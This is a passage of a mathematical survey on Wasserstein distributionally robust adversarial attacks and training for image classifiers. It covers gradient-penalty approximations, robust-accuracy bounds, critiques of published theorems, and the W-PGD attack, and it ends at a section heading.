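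For a finite set of images, a short argument covers the missing cases if the loss also has a gradient at every image. For movements shorter than a distance $\eta$, the linear approximation is as accurate as we like if $\eta$ is small enough. For finite $p > 1$, longer movements satisfy $d \le d^{\,p}/\eta^{\,p-1}$, so together they raise the expected loss by at most $L\delta^p/\eta^{\,p-1}$. With $\eta$ fixed, this is negligible compared with $\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks. For $p = \infty$, no movement is longer than $\eta$ once $\delta < \eta$. The Lipschitz condition alone isn't enough, because a loss such as $|x - 0.5|$ satisfies it but has no gradient at 0.5.

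Bartl and colleagues also require that the reference distribution put no probability on the boundary of the permitted inputs. Photographs often violate this condition, since any image with a fully black or fully bright pixel lies on the boundary of $[0,1]^n$. The attacker cannot darken a black pixel, so $\Upsilon$ overstates the slope if darkening that pixel would raise the loss. Setting such gradient entries to zero before taking the norm corrects this. If the second pixel of the second image above is already at 1, its gradient entry of 1.2 becomes 0, and $\Upsilon$ for $p = r = 2$ falls from 0.92 to 0.35. The correction matters especially for handwritten digits on a black background.

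### A penalty on the gradient

To first order, minimizing the worst-case loss means minimizing the ordinary loss plus $\delta\Upsilon$. The extra term penalizes large gradients, and $p$ and $r$ determine how their size is measured. The penalty uses the $l_1$ norm of each gradient when the attacker has $r = \infty$, and the $l_2$ norm when $r = 2$. With $p = \infty$, it averages these norms over the images. With $p = 2$, it takes their root mean square, which weights large gradients more heavily.

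If the gradient norm of image $i$ rises slightly, $\Upsilon$ rises by $\frac1N(\|g_i\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ times as much. The worst perturbation moves the image a distance of $\delta(\|g_i\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$, so the penalty acts most strongly on the images that the attacker would move furthest. In the example with $p = r = 2$, the factors $(\|g_i\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ are again 0.54 and 1.31.

Bai and colleagues propose training with this penalty but did not test the method. For $p = \infty$ the penalty is an ordinary average, so the program can estimate it from each batch. For finite $p$, it depends on the whole data set through $\Upsilon$, so their algorithm uses the value of $\Upsilon$ from the previous pass through the data and estimates the rest from the current batch. Each update also needs derivatives of the pixel gradient with respect to the network's parameters, which ordinary training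 does not need. Their update formula uses the signs of the gradient for every norm, but this is correct only for $s = 1$, and other norms need $h(g)$ instead.

Bartl and colleagues suggest $\Upsilon$ as a measure of a network's robustness that depends neither on its architecture nor on a particular attack, but it does depend on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives the correct class of an image a probability of 0.9, and its weights have an $l_1$ norm of 100. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at this image is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. Multiplying all scores by five leaves every prediction unchanged, and the image is still only 0.022 away from misclassification. But the probability of the correct class is now almost 1, and the slope falls to 0.008. At a budget of 8/255, the linear estimate of the worst loss is 0.0003, while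 the true value is 4.7. A network can thus have a small $\Upsilon$ because it is overconfident, and a penalty on $\Upsilon$ may encourage overconfidence.

The penalty depends on the type of ambiguity set. According to Bartl and colleagues, Lam (2016) showed that for a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius $\delta^2$, the worst-case loss rises by about $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$ times the standard deviation of the loss. Such an attacker can only change how often each existing image occurs, so he gains from differences in loss between images. The Wasserstein attacker gains from the slope of the loss, so he can raise the loss even if the data consist of a single image.

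### How much robust training gains at small budgets

Bartl and colleagues find that robust training brings no first-order gain over parameters that minimize the ordinary loss. Changing these parameters by an amount of order $\delta$ raises the ordinary loss by only order $\delta^2$. The same change alters $\Upsilon$ by order $\delta$, so the penalty $\delta\Upsilon$ also changes by only order $\delta^2$. If several parameter settings share the lowest ordinary loss, the one with the smallest $\Upsilon$ is best for small budgets.

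Linear regression with one input illustrates the size of the effect. Let the input have a mean square of 1, the true coefficient be 2, and the noise be independent of the input, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under an attack with $p = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the ordinary coefficient has a worst-case squared error of 1.440, compared with 1 without an attack. The best robust coefficient is about 1.90 and lowers the worst-case error only to 1.428.

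The usual budgets for image classifiers seem much too large for this argument to apply. Bai and colleagues omit the ordinarily trained networks on RobustBench from their results because these are not robust to any attack. Many adversarially trained networks, however, keep more than half of their accuracy at the same budgets.

### Robust training as exact regularization

In some models the worst-case loss equals a penalized loss at every budget, not only at small ones. One example is linear regression with $p = 2$, whose exact worst-case loss under the Euclidean norm we have already used. Bartl and colleagues cite a result by Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019) that covers other pixel norms too. If the inputs may take any value, the worst-case loss is

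$$\big(R + \delta\|\theta\|_s\big)^2,$$

where $R$ is again the root mean square of the errors. Minimizing this is the same as minimizing $R + \delta\|\theta\|_s$. With $r = \infty$ and hence $s = 1$, the result is the square-root LASSO, an established regression method that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With $r = 2$ the penalty is the Euclidean length of $\theta$, and the method is closely related to ridge regression.

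The first-order formula agrees with this result. The loss on record $i$ is $e_i^2$, where $e_i$ is the error, and its gradient has norm $2|e_i|\,\|\theta\|_s$. The root mean square of these norms is $2R\|\theta\|_s$, which is the slope of the exact expression at $\delta = 0$. The linear estimate omits only the last term, $\delta^2\|\theta\|_s^2$. With $R = 1$ and $\delta\|\theta\|_s = 0.1$, the estimate is 1.20 and the exact value is 1.21.

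Bartl and colleagues also derive how the best coefficients change. For a small budget they are approximately

$$\theta - \delta R\, D^{-1} h(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the ordinary least-squares coefficients and $D$ for the average of $xx^{\mathsf T}$. The vector $h(\theta)$ is $\theta/\|\theta\|_2$ for $s = 2$ and consists of the coefficients' signs for $s = 1$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, the first attacker makes the designer shrink all coefficients by the same percentage. The second makes him shift them all toward zero by the same amount. In a simulation of the second case with 2,000 observations and ten inputs, the approximation was very close to the exact solution. For the single input above it gives 1.9, and the exact coefficient is 1.8995.

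For classification, we have already seen that regularization is exact for logistic regression with $p = 1$ and an infinite label penalty, where the added term is $\delta\|\beta\|_s$. Le and colleagues report that Chu and colleagues (2026) established sufficient conditions for exact regularization. Their applications include binary linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss or the hinge loss, $\max\{0, 1 - m\}$ for a margin $m$.

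The exponent $p$ determines whether the penalty $\delta\|\beta\|_s$ appears inside or outside the loss. For $p = \infty$, each margin falls by $\delta\|\beta\|_s$, so the logistic loss on an image with margin $m$ becomes $\log(1 + e^{-m + \delta\|\beta\|_s})$. The penalty then has little effect on images with a large margin. For $p = 1$, the full penalty is added to the loss, even if every image has a large margin.

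### The failure at p = 1

As $p$ falls toward 1, $q$ tends to infinity and $\Upsilon$ tends to the largest gradient norm in the data. For losses that are linear in the pixels, this is the correct slope for $p = 1$, since the attacker spends the whole budget on the steepest image. For other losses it can be too small. In logistic regression, the exact slope is $\|\beta\|_s$, but the gradient norm at an image is $\|\beta\|_s$ times the probability of the wrong class, so it is always smaller.

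Bartl and colleagues give a simple counterexample. All the probability lies at $x = 0$, the loss is $x^2$, and $x$ may range from −1 to 1. The gradient at 0 is zero, so $\Upsilon = 0$. An attacker with $p = 1$ can nevertheless move a share $\delta$ of the probability to $x = 1$ and raise the expected loss to $\delta$. The proof above breaks down for the same reason: for $p = 1$, long movements can contribute up to $L\delta$, which is no longer negligible. For a finite set of images, the correct slope is

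$$\max_i \sup_{x' \ne x_i} \frac{J(x', y_i) - J(x_i, y_i)}{\|x' - x_i\|_r},$$

where $J(x, y)$ is the loss on image $x$ with label $y$. This is the steepest average rise from any image in the data to any other possible image, however far away.

The formula is also unreliable for exponents just above 1. In the counterexample, the worst-case loss is $\delta^p$ for all $p$ between 1 and 2. The formula therefore gives the correct slope at zero for $p = 1.1$, but at $\delta = 8/255$ the loss is 0.022, while the linear estimate is zero. With $p = 2$, the loss at the same $\delta$ is only 0.001.

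### Kinks and larger budgets

The loss of a network with ReLU activations has kinks, where its gradient jumps. Bartl and colleagues extend their theorem to such losses for the Euclidean norm if the reference distribution has a density, so that images fall on a kink with probability zero. A finite test set has no density, but its images rarely lie exactly on a kink, and for a Lipschitz loss the argument for finite sets then applies. The linear estimate may still be accurate only for a tiny budget, because a small movement can take an image across a kink. The formula is useless for the count of errors, which is constant except for jumps at the decision boundary, so $\Upsilon$ is usually zero. Bounds on accuracy require either a surrogate loss or the images' distances to that boundary.

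Even a smooth loss can rise much faster than we would predict from its slope at the original image. This happens under a pointwise attack ($p = r = \infty$) on the linear classifier with a weight norm of 100 and a probability of 0.9 for the correct class.

| Budget | True worst-case loss | Linear estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
| 2/255 | 0.218 | 0.184 | 0.211 |
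| 4/255 | 0.427 | 0.262 | 0.373 |
| 8/255 | 1.270 | 0.419 | 0.862 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the linear estimate is a third of the true loss. The logistic loss is nearly flat when the classifier is confident and steepens as the attack lowers the margin, from a slope of 10 at the original image to 72 at the perturbed one. For finite $p$ and under slightly stronger conditions, Bartl and colleagues show that the slope of $V$ at any budget has the same form as $\Upsilon$, with the gradients taken at the images of a worst-case distribution for that budget. The linear estimate is therefore too low if these gradients grow during the attack and too high if the loss levels off.

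Bai and colleagues find that a pointwise budget of 8/255 is too large for the linear estimate to work on most of the RobustBench networks, and that the estimate is then too low. They noticed this because some of the accuracy bounds they derived from the estimate were higher than the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack.

For $p = 2$ they recommend even smaller budgets, and test some of their bounds at 1/510 and 1/255 under the $l_\infty$ norm. This is because, under the formula for the worst perturbation, an image with five times the typical gradient moves by about $5\delta$, or 40/255 when $\delta = 8/255$. The linear approximation therefore has to hold over the longest distances for the images with the largest gradients, which also contribute most to $\Upsilon$.

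### Second-order expansions

A more accurate estimate has to include curvature. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let $c$ be the largest value of $\frac12 v^{\mathsf T}Hv$ over all $v$ of length 1. Moving an image by $d$ then adds at most about $c\,d^2$ to the linear term. For $p > 2$, Hölder's inequality with the exponents $p/2$ and $u = p/(p-2)$ leads to the bound of Bartl and colleagues,

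$$V(\delta) \le V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon + \delta^2\big(\mathbf{E}_P[c^{\,u}]\big)^{1/u} + o(\delta^2).$$

The exponent $u$ is 2 for $p = 4$ and tends to 1 as $p$ grows, so for a nearly pointwise attack the last term is close to an average of the curvatures. As $p$ falls toward 2, $u$ tends to infinity and the most strongly curved image determines the term. The bound is therefore tighter for large $p$, which is consistent with the smaller budgets that Bai and colleagues use for $p = 2$.

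Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, replaces this upper bound with an exact expansion for every finite $p > 1$. He writes it out for inputs with a single coordinate and states that it extends to several. For an expected loss under the Euclidean norm, it reads

$$V(\delta) = V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon + \frac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbf{E}_P\big[T^{\mathsf T} H\, T\big] + o(\delta^2),$$

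where $T$ is the worst first-order perturbation divided by $\delta$. One can thus reuse the perturbation from the linear formula, although the truly worst one also takes curvature into account. The reason is that $T$ already maximizes the linear gain for the given budget. A correction of order $\delta$ that respects the budget leaves this gain unchanged up to terms of order $\delta^2$, and multiplying by $\delta$ makes the effect on the loss negligible.

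In linear regression with $p = 2$, record $i$ moves by $\delta|e_i|/R$ in the direction that enlarges its error. The second-order term is then $\delta^2\|\theta\|_2^2$, which equals the difference between the worst-case loss and the linear estimate, so the second-order expansion is exact.

The theorem's conditions do not fit image classifiers well. Sauldubois assumes that no single input has positive probability, which excludes every finite test set. He also needs gradients bounded away from zero and, for an expected loss, strong concavity, so that the loss rises ever more slowly along the gradient. In a linear classifier, however, cross-entropy is convex, and its gradient nearly vanishes on confident predictions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the expansion still holds for squared error, which violates the concavity condition. In the table above, adding the second-order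 term reduces the error considerably at 4/255, but at 8/255 the estimate is still a third too low.

Sauldubois tests the expansion on an example with two coordinates, in which the objective depends on the distribution partly through an average. The linear estimate deviates clearly from the true worst case once the radius exceeds 0.25, while the second-order estimate stays close. This radius is on the scale of his example and can't be read as a pixel budget. He also trains a neural network to find the worst perturbation itself, which is much faster when the network starts from the second-order solution than from random parameters. Higher-order expansions also exist, but he considers the third-order formula already too intricate to handle.

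## The worst-case accuracy

The count of errors has no useful gradient, so we compute robust accuracy from each image's distance to misclassification. For an image $x$ with label $y$, this distance is

$$\tau(x,y) = \min\{\|x'-x\|_r : x' \in [0,1]^n,\ \text{the classifier errs on } (x',y)\}.$$

The smallest perturbation that causes an error has size zero for an image that the classifier already gets wrong. We count a tie between the two highest scores as an error, so for a continuous network a smallest perturbation exists whenever some input makes the network err on the label.

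### From distances to accuracy

For $p = \infty$, the attacker may move every image by up to $\delta$, so it causes an error on every image with $\tau \le \delta$. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of images with $\tau > \delta$.

For finite $p$, let $\tau_i$ be the distance of the $i$-th of $N$ images, and let the attacker move an amount $v_i$ of its probability to a point where the classifier errs. This uses at least $\tau_i^{\,p} v_i$ of the budget, and he gains nothing by moving probability further or by moving it without causing an error. The largest share of errors is

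$$1 - A_\delta = \max\Big\{\sum_i v_i \;:\; 0 \le v_i \le \tfrac1N,\ \ \sum_i \tau_i^{\,p}\, v_i \le \delta^p\Big\}.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright, in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, recognize this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be divided. Here all goods are equally valuable and differ only in their weight $\tau_i^{\,p}$, so the best strategy is to take the lightest first. The attacker therefore starts with the images closest to misclassification and continues until the average of $\tau_i^{\,p}$ over all images, counting unflipped images as zero, reaches $\delta^p$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright state the result for $p = 1$ with a general transport cost, so it covers every finite exponent if we take $d^{\,p}$ as the cost and $\delta^p$ as the budget.

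For example, let ten correctly classified images have distances of 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 16, 20 and 30, in units of 1/255, and let $\delta = 8$. For $p = 2$, the squared movements can add up to at most $10 \times 64 = 640$. Flipping the first seven images uses $4 + 16 + 36 + 49 + 81 + 100 + 144 = 430$. The remaining 210 is enough for 82% of the eighth image, which needs 256.

| Exponent | Total budget | Images flipped in full | Budget used on them | Share of next image flipped | Robust accuracy |
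|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 1$ | 80 | 8 | 66 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 13.0% |
| $p = 2$ | 640 | 7 | 430 | 210/256 = 0.82 | 21.8% |
| $p = 4$ | 40,960 | 6 | 20,530 | 20,430/20,736 = 0.99 | 30.1% |
| $p = \infty$ | 8 per image | 4 | – | – | 60.0% |

Without splitting, the accuracies for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ would be 20% and 30%.

The dual form with a price $\lambda$ on movement confirms these figures. For the count of errors it becomes

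$$1 - A_\delta = \inf_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{\lambda\delta^p + \mathbf{E}_P\big[\max\{0,\ 1 - \lambda\tau^p\}\big]\Big\}.$$

An error is worth 1 to the attacker, so he flips an image only if the penalty $\lambda\tau^p$ is below 1. At the best $\lambda$, the penalty is exactly 1 for the image that he splits. For $p = 2$ this gives $\lambda = 1/256$, and the two terms, 0.250 and 0.532, add up to the 78.2% of errors in the table.

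Bai and colleagues describe the distributional attacker as perturbing images near the boundary slightly and those farther away more. This holds only up to a cut-off distance, which is 16 in the example for $p = 2$. The attacker does not perturb images beyond it.

The accuracy falls to zero once $\delta$ reaches $(\mathbf{E}_P[\tau^p])^{1/p}$. In the example, this threshold is the mean distance of 11.6 for $p = 1$, the root mean square of 14.1 for $p = 2$ and the longest distance of 30 for $p = \infty$.

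For deep networks, the exact distances are hard to compute, but the knapsack works with bounds on them because increasing a distance never lowers robust accuracy. An attack finds some misclassified image near $x$, though perhaps not the nearest, so it gives an upper bound on $\tau$ and hence on robust accuracy. If a proof rules out errors within some radius of each image, those radii give a lower bound on robust accuracy for every $p$.

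### Distances as a training objective

Accuracy under a pointwise attack ($p = \infty$) depends only on which distances exceed $\delta$. In the example, raising the smallest distance from 2 to 7 leaves this accuracy at 60%. For $p = 1$, the same change means the attacker needs a total perturbation of 71 instead of 66 for the first eight images, and robust accuracy rises from 13% to 15.5%.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright put this in terms of conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share of cases. The worst-case error is at most $\rho$ exactly when $\rho$ times the average of $\tau^p$ over the share $\rho$ of images with the smallest $\tau$ is at least $\delta^p$. Minimizing the worst-case error therefore means maximizing the average of $\tau^p$ over the most vulnerable images, whose share of all images equals the lowest attainable worst-case error.

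For very small budgets, only the correctly classified image closest to the decision boundary matters. If its distance to the boundary is $\tau_{\min}$ and the attacker cannot move all of its probability mass across, the attack adds $(\delta/\tau_{\min})^p$ to the share of errors. The best classifier then has the largest $\tau_{\min}$ among those with the fewest errors on the unperturbed data, which generalizes the classical maximum-margin classifier. For $p = \infty$, by contrast, all classifiers that make no errors within $\delta$ of the data are equally good, even if one has a much larger margin. The preference for larger margins under finite $p$ is exact only for $\delta < \gamma N^{-1/p}$, where $\gamma$ is the largest attainable margin. With 50,000 training images and $p = 2$, the budget would have to be below $\gamma/224$.

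### How accuracy falls at small budgets

With thousands of images, even a small budget usually flips many of them, and we can describe the distances by a density. Let $f(u)$ be the density of $\tau$ at distance $u$ among correctly classified images, scaled so that its integral is the clean accuracy. Assume that $f$ is continuous near zero and that $f(0) > 0$. If the attacker flips all images up to a cut-off $t$, the lost accuracy and the budget he uses are approximately

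$$\int_0^t f(u)\,du \approx f(0)\,t, \qquad \int_0^t u^p f(u)\,du \approx \frac{f(0)\,t^{p+1}}{p+1} = \delta^p .$$

Solving the second equation for $t$ and inserting the result into the first gives

$$A - A_\delta \approx (p+1)^{1/(p+1)}\,\big(f(0)\,\delta\big)^{p/(p+1)},$$

where $A$ is the clean accuracy. The lost accuracy grows as the square root of $\delta$ for $p = 1$, as $\delta^{2/3}$ for $p = 2$ and in proportion to $\delta$ only for $p = \infty$. Halving the budget halves the damage of a pointwise attack but reduces that of an attack with $p = 1$ by only 29%.

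The quantity $f(0)\,\delta$ is the accuracy lost to a pointwise attack with the same budget, so we can convert one loss into the other.

| Points lost for $p = \infty$ | $p = 4$ | $p = 2$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 16.9 | 28.3 |

In the middle row, an attacker with $p = 1$ flips images up to $14\delta$ away, because he can use on them the budget that a pointwise attacker wastes on images too far away to flip.

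The formula is exact if the density is constant up to the cut-off, so it can be roughly right even at larger budgets. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, AutoAttack with $\delta = 8/255$ lowers accuracy from 84.6% to 55.5%. A constant density would imply robust accuracies of about 21% for $p = 2$ and 8% for $p = 1$. The best attacks that Le and colleagues ran on this network left 25% and 13%. These figures are upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy, so they are compatible with the prediction. One network is a weak test, and the distances for other networks may be distributed differently.

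The exponent $p/(p+1)$ holds only when $f(0) > 0$. If training has left few images near the boundary, so that $f$ rises from zero in proportion to the distance, the same calculation gives a loss of accuracy that grows as $\delta^{2p/(p+2)}$. This is $\delta^{2/3}$ for $p = 1$, $\delta$ for $p = 2$ and $\delta^2$ for $p = \infty$.

According to Le and colleagues, Yang and Gao (2022) also studied the count of errors over a Wasserstein ball and related its regularizing effect to the radius and the density near the decision boundary, the two quantities in the formula above. Penalizing $f(0)$ in training would push images away from the boundary, whereas the penalty $\Upsilon$ on loss gradients can shrink even when the images' distances from the boundary don't change.

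### A lower bound computed from the loss

Because the distances are expensive to compute, Bai and colleagues derive a bound on accuracy from the worst-case loss $V(\delta)$. Let $C$ be the average loss on correctly classified images and $W$ the average loss on misclassified ones, both without an attack. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the share of accuracy that survives:

$$\frac{A_\delta}{A} \;\ge\; \frac{W - V(\delta)}{W - V(0)} + o(\delta).$$

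Since $V(0) = AC + (1-A)W$, this is equivalent to

$$A - A_\delta \;\le\; \frac{V(\delta) - V(0)}{W - C} + o(\delta).$$

When an attack causes an image to be misclassified, the loss on that image rises from about $C$ to about $W$, so an attack that raises the total loss only slightly can cause only a few errors. If $C = 0.3$, $W = 2.3$ and an attack can raise the average loss by 0.2, it should reduce accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

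To avoid running a long attack, Bai and colleagues estimate $V(\delta)$ from the slope $\Upsilon$ or from the loss after a single attack step, and use whichever gives the lower bound on accuracy. For a batch of 100 images, computing this bound and an upper bound from the same step took at most 1.5 seconds on average for each type of network, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds.

However, an image that has only just crossed the boundary has almost the same loss as before. The attacker flips such images first, and each of them may cost far less loss than $W - C$. To exclude this, Bai and colleagues assume that every distribution $Q$ in the ball classifies some images correctly and some incorrectly, and that

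$$W_p\big(Q(\cdot|S),\,P(\cdot|S)\big) + W_p\big(Q(\cdot|S^c),\,P(\cdot|S^c)\big) = o(\delta).$$

Here $S$ is the set of correctly classified labelled images, $S^c$ is its complement, and $Q(\cdot|S)$ is the distribution $Q$ restricted to $S$ and rescaled to total probability 1. They interpret the condition to mean that the classes are well separated, so a small attack rarely succeeds.

The formula requires much more than this. Suppose all images are more than $\delta$ from the decision boundary and the attacker moves each of them by $\delta$. No prediction changes. But if $\delta$ is small compared with the distances between the images, each image's best match is its own shifted copy, so both terms of the condition equal $\delta$. Their sum, $2\delta$, is not negligible compared with $\delta$.

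No continuous network satisfies the condition on a finite set of images. On such a set, every correctly classified image has a positive $\tau$, so for small enough $\delta$ the attacker can move all of these images by $\delta$ without causing an error, and the first term alone equals $\delta$. The proof uses the condition to combine the correctly classified part of one distribution with the misclassified part of another. Without the condition, the combination may lie outside the ball by an amount of order $\delta$, which is as large as the effect the theorem is meant to quantify.

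The small-budget law shows that we cannot drop the condition either. Let one-pixel images of a single class be spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and let the classifier be correct when the pixel value $x$ exceeds 0.1. Let the loss be $0.1 - x$, the signed distance to the boundary, which is negative on the correct side. Then $C = -0.45$ and $W = 0.05$. No attack within the budget can raise the average loss by more than $\delta$, so the theorem would limit the lost accuracy to $2\delta$, apart from the error term. For $p = 2$, the attacker removes $1.44\,\delta^{2/3}$. At $\delta = 8/255$, this is 14.3 points, compared with a limit of 6.3, and the ratio of the lost accuracy to the limit grows without bound as $\delta$ shrinks. For $p = \infty$, the lost accuracy is $\delta$, so the bound holds in this example. In general, to first order, the pointwise bound requires $f(0) \le \Upsilon/(W-C)$, which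 can fail if many images lie near the boundary.

If we replace the printed condition with its verbal explanation and require the lost accuracy itself to be $o(\delta)$, the theorem is true but trivial. The surviving share of accuracy is then $1 - o(\delta)$ without any calculation of the loss. The lost accuracy is also $o(\delta)$ on a finite test set when $p > 1$. If the budget is too small to flip even one whole image, the lost accuracy is $(\delta/\tau_{\min})^p$ for finite $p$ and zero for $p = \infty$.

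The version published at NeurIPS 2023 has the same condition and proof as the preprint. In it, Bai and colleagues changed their description of the bounds from "certified" to "asymptotically certified" and added that they have no theoretical guarantee of the range of budgets for which the bounds work.

### The bound on trained networks

Bai and colleagues report that their upper and lower bounds enclose the measured ratio very well on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for pointwise attacks with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the linear estimate of $V(\delta)$ is too low, and some of the lower bounds are wrong because they exceed the ratio measured under AutoAttack.

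As a rule of thumb, Bai and colleagues suggest comparing the bound from one attack step with the bound from five. If the two differ markedly, one should use the five-step bound and perhaps check it against ten steps. Using more steps improves the estimate of the loss, but inferring accuracy from that loss can still fail, as in the one-pixel example.

The comparison is less informative for $p = 2$ because the reference accuracy comes from the distributional attack of Bai and colleagues, and Le and colleagues have found much stronger attacks at larger budgets. A computed bound may therefore be below the measured accuracy but still above the true robust accuracy.

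### Why a surrogate loss can rank classifiers wrongly

Even if we could compute the worst-case loss exactly, the classifier with the lower loss would not always have the higher robust accuracy. One reason is that the attack that raises the loss most may cause few errors. Take the ten images again with $p = 2$ and $\delta = 8$, and let the loss rise steadily as an image moves toward and beyond the boundary. The attacker who maximizes this loss moves every image by 8, as a pointwise attacker would, and leaves an accuracy of 60%. If the loss stops rising once the classifier errs, he uses less budget on the nearest images and can move the others by 9.5, which causes one more error and leaves 50%. Both figures are above the true robust accuracy of 21.8%, because the attacker also raises the loss by moving distant images that never reach the boundary.

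Le and colleagues ask which losses always give the same ranking as the count of errors. Their first theorem requires the two rankings to agree for every finite data set, every positive budget and every pair of classifiers, where a classifier may be any measurable function from images to scores. This happens only if the loss has the form

$$b_y + a\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the classifier errs}\}, \qquad a > 0,$$

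where $b_y$ may depend on the label. As we saw for the label-preserving cost, the constants $b_y$ do not affect the ranking, so in effect only the count of errors itself qualifies. The theorem holds for every exponent $p$ and every pixel norm $r$ from 1 to infinity, so no choice of threat model removes the problem.

Equally robust classifiers can have different cross-entropy losses. Suppose there are two classes, and a classifier gives the first class the score $t > 0$ and the second the score 0 for every image. It classifies all images of the first class correctly, and no attack can change this. But its cross-entropy on these images is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$, which is 0.64 for $t = 0.1$ and 0.05 for $t = 3$. A loss that ranked these classifiers correctly by robustness would be the same for every $t$.

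Differences in confidence among correct predictions can affect the average loss more than errors do. A classifier that is correct and very confident on most images but wrong on a few can have a lower average loss than one that is always correct but less confident. To extend this argument to attacks, Le and colleagues place the images so far apart that the attacker can hardly reach a region where the scores differ. In a bounded space they reduce the perturbation budget instead, so the first theorem also holds there.

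The second theorem concerns the size of the disagreement. It applies to losses for which some correct predictions have at least as high a loss as the mildest errors, although the best correct predictions have a lower one. For example, cross-entropy with ten classes can give a barely correct prediction a loss of almost $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ if all scores are nearly equal, and an error a loss as low as $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if two classes have nearly all the probability. The theorem also covers the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, and the difference-of-logits ratio used in AutoAttack. This ratio divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

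For any such loss and any positive budget, there are data and two classifiers such that one has a robust accuracy of 100% and the other a robust accuracy as close to zero as we like, yet the second has the lower worst-case loss. We can build an example for cross-entropy and $p = 2$:

- The first classifier gives constant scores with $t = 0.01$. It is always correct, and its worst-case loss is 0.688.
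- The second is correct with almost no loss everywhere except at a single point, where its two scores are tied. All the data lie at a distance of $1.005\,\delta$ from this point.

The attacker can move 99% of the probability to the tied point, since $0.99 \times 1.005^2 \approx 1$. The second classifier's robust accuracy is therefore 1%, but its worst-case loss is only $0.99 \times \log 2 \approx 0.686$. For $p = \infty$, Le and colleagues put 99% of the data within reach of the tied point and the rest out of reach.

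The example is artificial because a trained network is continuous and does not err at isolated points. The first classifier also does badly only because its scores are so small. If we multiply them by 1,000, its loss almost vanishes and the ranking is correct. The theorem therefore concerns comparisons between given classifiers and does not imply that training on a worst-case surrogate loss produces a poor one. Training may still produce a poor classifier when the choice of classifiers is limited. Le and colleagues cite Ben-David and colleagues (2012), who showed that, even without an attack, the linear classifier that minimizes a convex surrogate can be wrong almost everywhere when another linear classifier is almost always correct.

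For two classes and a linear classifier, one can avoid the surrogate by optimizing the scale together with the direction of the weights. If the inputs may take any value, the distance to misclassification is $\max\{0, m\}/\|\beta\|_s$, where $m$ is the margin. We insert this into the dual form for $p = 1$ and scale the weights so that $\|\beta\|_s = \lambda$. As Ho-Nguyen and Wright show, minimizing the worst-case share of errors is then the same as minimizing

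$$\delta\|\beta\|_s + \mathbf{E}_P\big[\min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ 1-m\}\}\big].$$

The expression inside the expectation is the ramp loss. It resembles the hinge loss but never exceeds 1, so a badly misclassified point counts no more than a narrowly misclassified one. The objective is not convex, so a descent method could get stuck before reaching the global minimum. Ho-Nguyen and Wright found that standard methods nevertheless seemed to reach it in their experiments, and they prove that it is the only stationary point for a class of spherically symmetric distributions.

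Cross-entropy can also rank real networks wrongly. Le and colleagues compared the adversarially trained ResNet-18 with eight other CIFAR-10 networks under the $l_\infty$ norm at $\delta = 8/255$. For each network, they maximized the share of errors and the cross-entropy separately over the same candidate perturbations. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18, for $p = 1$, $2$ and $\infty$. Selecting the network with the lower cross-entropy would therefore select the less accurate of the two, although the attacks give only upper bounds on their robust accuracies.

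In a second comparison, Le and colleagues tested each pair of networks on a data set of one unmodified test image. One network misclassified the image, while the other classified it and all its candidate perturbations correctly. Under attack, the first network had 0% accuracy and the second had 100%, but the first had the lower cross-entropy in all eight pairs and for all three exponents. They selected the images to produce this result, so it does not show how often such reversals happen. They recommend using surrogate losses to search for damaging perturbations, and then counting errors to decide how to divide the budget among them.

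## Attacks and training measured on image classifiers

Published robust accuracies for large networks come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true values. For finite $p$, these bounds can be far too high. A newer attack has lowered some accuracies from 2023 by more than 20 points.

### Projected gradient descent with a common budget

Bai and colleagues turned the formula for the worst small perturbation into an attack for larger budgets. They call it W-PGD because it extends projected gradient descent to Wasserstein balls. It repeats three steps, 50 times in their main experiments:

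1. Compute the loss gradient $g_i$ at the current version of each test image, and from the norms of all these gradients compute $\Upsilon$.
2. Move each image by $\alpha\,(\|g_i\|_s/\Upsilon)^{q-1}$ in the direction $h(g_i)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. If the perturbed test set has left the ball, multiply every perturbation by $\delta/d$, where $d$ is the distance between the perturbed and the original test set.

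Computing $d$ exactly requires matching 10,000 perturbed images to 10,000 originals at the lowest total transport cost. Bai and colleagues instead pair each image with its own perturbation, which gives an upper bound on $d$. This pairing wastes little of the budget because the perturbations are usually much shorter than the distances between different photographs.

Suppose three images have moved by 4, 8 and 16, in units of 1/255, and the budget is 8 with $p = 2$. The root mean square of the movements is 10.6, so the projection multiplies each by 0.76, giving 3.0, 6.0 and 12.1. If the first image had just crossed the decision boundary at 4, the classifier again classifies it correctly, and the attack has to push it across the boundary again in a later round.

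For $p = r = 2$, this scaling gives the nearest point of the permitted set, because the budget limits the Euclidean norm of all pixel changes taken together. For $r = \infty$, it generally gives a permitted point that isn't the nearest. For $p = r = \infty$, each image has its own limit, and the attack is ordinary PGD.

### A loss that ignores existing errors

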